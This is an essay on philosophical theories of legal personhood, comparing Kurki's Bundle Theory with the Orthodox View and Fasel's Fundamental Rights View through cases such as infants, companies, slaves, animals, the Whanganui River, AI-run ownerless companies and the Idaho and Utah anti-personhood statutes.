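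The idea of an ownerless company comes from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that American company law might allow a founder to put an AI in charge of a company and then withdraw for good. Kurki doesn't assess whether the law allows this, but agrees that if it did, the AI would become a legal person.

### Can anything be a legal person?

Kurki separately argues that there are limits to what a legislature can make a legal person. A passive legal person must be able to hold claim-rights, which on the interest theory requires having interests, and an active one must be able to act. By these standards, the candidates are mainly sentient beings and organised groups, and possibly AI systems.

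Idols fail the test. If the law says that an idol owns a temple's land, Kurki thinks the platform is real but belongs to whoever administers it for the idol. He treats the Whanganui River in New Zealand similarly. A 2017 act describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements, and treats it as a legal person. Kurki accepts that this makes sense for someone who shares the Māori beliefs behind the act, since a living spiritual being could have interests. On a secular view of rivers, he thinks the act is still valid law, but a scholar may explain it as something other than personhood for the river itself. A legislature could also protect a river by setting up a legal person to manage it.

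The opposing position is the Anything-Goes View. Kurki quotes David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, who say that an AI can certainly be a legal person because all it takes is a decision by a legislature, a court or a head of state. Kurki calls this an assertion rather than an argument. He asks what it would mean to make a legal person of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 one afternoon. The example shows that some grants of personhood would be unintelligible, but Gunkel and Wales could accept that a sip of coffee can't be a legal person and still maintain that a river can, since people can at least hold money and go to court on a river's behalf.

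Siltala (2021) complains in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas* that Kurki leaves out the key issue of what we need the concept of legal personhood for. Siltala sees no objection in principle to appointing a priest or other guardian to speak for a sacred rock or forest, as priests already do for idols. Kurki replies that if the rock has no will, the priests are not conveying one, whatever they believe. The two could agree about what the priests may do with the rock's money, but they disagree about whether a description of the arrangement should treat the priests' beliefs as true.

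Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted. They may therefore find it odd that a river's lack of feelings should prevent it from being a legal person. Banaś (2021), in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?*, makes this objection and suggests that the limits are pragmatic. On such a view, the law could make a sip of coffee a legal person, but doing so would be useless. Kurki answers that legislatures decide which laws are valid, but not how scholars should best explain them. A positivist can accept this answer, but it leaves open whether the best explanation must refer to interests or only to the purposes people have in creating legal persons.

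One of Kurki's own examples supports Banaś. Suppose the AI running an ownerless company malfunctions and starts to pursue something that benefits nobody. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* still counts it as a legal person as long as the law enforces its contracts, because otherwise the people who owe it money would have duties to no one. This AI has no ultimate value and no longer serves any human project. Kurki counts it because contract law would otherwise be hard to understand, which sounds much more like a pragmatic limit than a metaphysical one.

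The case against the Orthodox View doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. Someone could agree that a single right is not enough to make something a legal person, and still think that New Zealand's Parliament made a river a legal person by giving it many rights. A will theorist could also hold the Orthodox View and exclude rivers because they can't make choices. Kurki's limits on what can be a legal person depend on the interest theory and a judgement about what has value, but his objections about infants, wives and outlaws don't depend on either.

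## Can the Orthodox View be repaired, or must it be replaced?

Kurki models his alternative, the Bundle Theory, on ownership. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, lend it, sell it and stop others from taking it. Many theorists treat ownership as a bundle of such rights, and someone who has promised never to sell the bicycle still owns it. Kurki thinks legal personhood works much the same way. He calls the legal positions in its bundle "incidents" and lists nine.

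The table below shows how the nine incidents apply to four cases, ignoring many local exceptions. "Special rights" arise from particular dealings, such as contracts.

| Incident | Newborn | Company | Antebellum slave | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Yes | Has no body to protect | Partly, for life | Only from cruelty |
| Can have special rights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
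| Can own property | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody may own it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can sue, through a representative if necessary | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Can get compensation for harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can count as the victim of a crime | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Manages its own legal affairs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Answers for its own conduct | No | Yes | Yes, in criminal law | No |

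Whether someone is a legal person depends on how many incidents they have and which ones, not on any single incident. Newborns lack the last two incidents and companies are owned by shareholders, but lawyers count both as persons. A wife under coverture could not own movable goods, but it would be odd to conclude that she was not a legal person at all. Kurki says that the central kinds of legal person have all or nearly all of the incidents, but that someone can lack some and still qualify, at least for limited purposes.

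On this theory, a dog can have a right against cruelty without being a legal person, because it has almost none of the other incidents on the list. Children and married women gained incidents over time, so their legal personhood grew. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* describes the status of American slaves as purely onerous legal personhood, meaning they had legal duties without the benefits. Taken strictly, this contradicts the extensional belief that slaves were not legal persons, which Kurki uses against the Orthodox View. Kurki also treats being a thing as a cluster, so a slave could be both a thing and, to a small extent, a person.

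With the list, Kurki does not have to choose between theories of rights. A will theorist who denies that newborns have rights can call the protections in the table something else, but newborns will still have those protections.

### What the extra detail costs

Kurki admitted in 2019 that his theory is "significantly more complicated" than the Orthodox View. Fasel reports that Kurki defended it by appealing to Ockham's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. In Kurki's words, "the simpler explanation is only better all other things being equal", and he thinks they are not equal because the Orthodox View explains too little. In his 2023 book, he names two further drawbacks. A defender of the Bundle Theory has to explain how a legal person differs from a mere right-holder, and the theory draws no sharp line between persons and nonpersons.

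Folková points out that Kurki never gives a minimum set of incidents. Kurki answers that the incidents belong together because they work together in Western societies. Owning a house, for instance, is worth much less to someone who can't sue a trespasser. This explains why lawyers group the incidents under one name, but not how many it takes to be a legal person.

Kurki's Bundle Theory doesn't say how many incidents an entity needs to be a legal person. Clear cases don't need a threshold, since a newborn has seven of the nine incidents and a dog has hardly any. But the lack of one weakens Kurki's claim that his theory fits lawyers' beliefs better. The Orthodox View, combined with a theory of rights, has definite implications about dogs and slaves, some of which seem wrong. If legal persons merely need "many" incidents, one can fit the Bundle Theory to almost any list of persons by adjusting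 what counts as many, so some of its better fit comes from its vagueness.

Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, makes a different objection, that the law in force does not structure legal personhood as a cluster. Hermansson prefers a "dual structured" concept, intended to keep the benefits of earlier definitions without their main faults. The objection is illustrated by the New Zealand act on the Whanganui River, which provides that the river "has all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Parliament granted the whole status in one sentence, without going through the incidents. Kurki could reply that someone still has to work out what those rights and duties are, and that his list helps with this.

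### Fundamental rights instead of any rights

In 2021 Fasel proposed a simpler repair, the Fundamental Rights View, under which a legal person is a holder of fundamental rights. Fasel defines these roughly as complex legal protections of the holder's basic interests. Competing interests cannot easily override these protections, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. Fasel models fundamental rights on human rights, but animals could have them too.

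Fasel argues that this definition fits all five extensional beliefs. If it fits them as well as the Bundle Theory does, Kurki's appeal to Ockham's razor fails, because the simpler theory would explain just as much.

Born human beings are legal persons because they have human rights. Animals and foetuses generally are not, because their rights are too weak. A farmer's wish to sell pork, for example, is enough to override a pig's interest in staying alive. Slaves are a little harder to exclude, since the law sometimes punished people for killing them, and no interest is more basic than life. But slaves had no right to liberty, and they could not sue to enforce the protections they did have, so Fasel's requirement of access to the courts helps to exclude them.

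The definition is less successful at explaining the difference between infants and adults. Fasel says the view doesn't require all human beings to have the same fundamental rights, which allows for a difference but doesn't explain it. An adult can make contracts and is liable for debts and crimes, but liability is not a right, and Fasel expressly leaves duties aside.

Companies are persons on this view because many jurisdictions give them certain fundamental rights, such as the right to property. This seems wrong, because it makes their personhood depend on constitutional law. Suppose a country amended its constitution so that only human beings had fundamental rights. Its companies would still own factories, hire people and sue their debtors under ordinary law, and lawyers would surely still call them legal persons. The case is plausible, since Kurki remarks, as a broad generalisation, that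 companies in Europe are typically not subjects of fundamental rights law.

The Fundamental Rights View also has a threshold problem, because Fasel doesn't say whether one fundamental right is enough or how complex the protections must be. Kurki's list already includes access to the courts and the protection of basic interests, so one could describe Fasel's definition as using a small part of Kurki's bundle as the test. That test suits disputes about animals, which are Fasel's subject, much better than disputes about companies.

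### What Wise and Francione meant

Fasel attributes the Fundamental Rights View to two animal rights lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione. Kurki had read both as holding the Orthodox View, which Fasel thinks is uncharitable.

The evidence about Wise is mixed. In a 1998 article, he interprets Hohfeld as saying that legal relations hold only between persons. Since animals are legal things, this would mean they have no claim-rights, and Kurki reads Wise as saying so. But in the same article, Wise writes that criminal statutes in some jurisdictions have "already created legal claim-rights" for animals. His main subject there is what he calls dignity-rights, such as bodily integrity and liberty. Fasel is probably right about Wise's aim, though Kurki's reading has some basis in the text.

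Fasel's argument is stronger when applied to Francione, who accepted in 1995 that applying Hohfeld's framework would give animals "all sorts of rights". He doubted that these should be called rights, and reserved the term for "respect-based" rights, which stop people from treating the holder merely as a means. He even allowed that outright bans on some harmful practices give animals a few respect-based rights. Kurki called this a concession, perhaps made partly for tactical reasons.

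Francione's concession is awkward for Fasel as well. If respect-based rights are fundamental and animals already have a few, animals would seem to be legal persons. Fasel can avoid this conclusion by pointing out that animals usually can't enforce these rights in court.

Fasel thinks the misreading damages Kurki's main argument for replacing the Orthodox View. It somewhat weakens the argument within animal law, because Kurki blames Wise for much of the confusion there. It matters less elsewhere, since the Czech code and the judges in Tommy's case define persons by rights and duties regardless of what Wise and Francione believed. The two sides are also closer than the dispute suggests. Kurki agreed in 2019 that a thicker notion of rights, like Francione's, fits the extensional beliefs "much better".

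### Is the repaired view still orthodox?

In his 2023 book, Kurki calls Fasel's proposal a new formulation of the Orthodox View, but his own definitions suggest otherwise. The same chapter distinguishes formal views, on which calling something a legal person reveals little about its legal situation, from substantive ones, on which legal personhood requires a more specific status. Kurki's main example of a formal view is the Orthodox View. His example of a substantive view is that of the legal scholar Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry, who associates legal personhood with "a plethora of the most robust kinds of protections and rights". Fasel's definition is very similar to Beaudry's, and Fasel too contrasts it with the Orthodox View.

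In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) treats several rival theories as variations on the orthodox one. One of these, by Richard Cupp, ties personhood to membership of a species that can take part in a social contract. In Liebman's view, such theories only change the criteria for who receives rights and duties. Fasel instead changes which rights make someone a person, which is the change Kurki asked for.

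Fasel accepts Kurki's central claim that holding just any right is not enough for legal personhood, but disagrees about what should replace the old definition. Fasel's view is therefore better described as a replacement for the Orthodox View than as a small amendment to it. It does keep one attractive feature of the Orthodox View, a definition that fits in a single line.

### One status or several?

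Fasel also suggests giving up the search for a single concept of legal person. On this pluralist approach, different areas of law have different concepts, which resemble one another like members of a family but have no feature common to all of them. The Orthodox View might be right about private law and the Fundamental Rights View about public law.

The best evidence for pluralism is a Swiss ruling from September 2020. A citizens' initiative in Basel proposed fundamental rights for nonhuman primates, and the Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether the proposal would conflict with the Civil Code, which defines legal persons as holders of rights and duties. The court held that this definition does not apply in every area of Swiss law. It suggested that public law uses a different notion of legal person that is compatible with rights for primates. Fasel also cites a 2013 Oregon decision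 as treating a horse as a "person" under the doctrine that lets police enter property to protect someone from harm.

Kurki prefers one overarching concept because he thinks the incidents are functionally interconnected. Fasel objects that he never says what their common function is. Banaś makes this objection harder to answer by listing very different purposes that legal personhood can serve: helping the economy to run, protecting someone, or expressing a community's attitude towards something. Banaś asks whether the term "legal personhood" covers several distinct institutions, and in 2025 still considered the question largely unaddressed.

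Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, take a middle position. They think there are many personality statuses, which vary with the kind of entity and sometimes with the area of law. But they identify a central one, the general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, such as those from contracts. A pluralist would expect their central case, which comes from private law, to differ from Fasel's, which comes from human rights law.

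The definitions differ on whether winning his habeas corpus case would have made Tommy the chimpanzee a legal person. On the Rights-or-Duties View, combined with the interest theory, he was one before the case, because cruelty laws already gave him rights. On the Fundamental Rights View, an enforceable right to liberty would presumably have made him one. Kurki thinks it would have been misleading to call Tommy a legal person without qualification, since his status would still have been very different from that of a human being or a company. He would accept "legal person for the purposes of habeas corpus", but seems to prefer "subject of habeas corpus".

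Fasel replies that courts and the Nonhuman Rights Project already use the qualified phrase without difficulty, so it's unclear what Kurki's single concept adds. Kurki's preferred wording does make people less likely to infer that Tommy could also own a house. But the New York statute offers habeas corpus to a "person", so Tommy's lawyers had to argue that he was one.

### Legal subjects and legal persons

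In 2023 Kurki offered a partial compromise. He calls anything that holds a legal right or duty a legal subject, and keeps "legal person" for those with the richer status. The orthodox definition then still works, but as a definition of a legal subject. A dog protected by cruelty laws is a legal subject but not a legal person, so the contradiction about animals disappears. Kurki credits the idea to the legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski, who wrote about "non-personal subjects of law". Novelli and colleagues similarly use "legal subjectivity" for the bare possibility of having a right or duty.

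One can also be a subject of a particular area of law. Kurki says that Finnish criminal law protects the interests of human beings, artificial persons, foetuses and animals. Being a victim in the procedural sense, which Nordic lawyers describe as being "the one who owns the case", is a separate status. Making decisions in the proceedings, such as demanding punishment, is another. Kurki then says that we can see legal personhood as having specific subject statuses in various areas of law. This brings him close to Fasel's pluralism, and they now disagree mainly about whether to combine these statuses under one name.

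Kurki had already distinguished subjects from persons in 2019, and Fasel objected in 2021 that lawyers in civil-law countries largely treat the two terms as synonyms. For example, the German *Rechtssubjekt* and the French *sujet de droit* literally translate as "subject of law", but both mean "legal person". Kurki concedes that this terminology favours the Orthodox View and presents his distinction as a way to deal with it.

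English-speaking lawyers could adopt the distinction fairly easily. German lawyers would have to give two meanings to what is now one concept. In the Czech Republic, the distinction would also conflict with the Civil Code, which allows only persons to have rights. Kurki criticised the Orthodox View for contradicting what lawyers believe, but his compromise would require many of them to change how they think and speak, which counts against it.

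### Who needs the total?

Siltala would look at the specific rights and duties that the law gives an entity instead of asking whether it is a legal person. This approach is appealing given Kurki's own table, because a lawyer who wants to know whether a newborn can sue needs only one row of it.

Legislators also use the word "person", and someone has to interpret it. In 2022 Idaho enacted a law stating that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". Utah passed a similar law in 2024, which forbids government bodies to grant or recognise such personhood. Liebman considers the Bundle Theory the most compelling alternative to the Orthodox View, but argues that these statutes conflict with both. The sponsor of the Utah bill said it identifies personhood as "a human being, and that's it", although companies remain legal persons in both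 states.

The choice of definition could affect what these laws prohibit. If having any right makes an animal a person, and the interest theory is correct, Idaho can no longer give protection to an animal that has none, which its legislators can hardly have intended. On Fasel's definition, the law rules out an enforceable right to liberty of the kind sought for Tommy. On the Bundle Theory, a judge would have to decide how many incidents an animal may have before it becomes a person. If Idaho let a charity sue on behalf of mistreated dogs, for instance, the dogs would gain one incident, and the judge couldn't determine from Kurki's theory whether that is too many.
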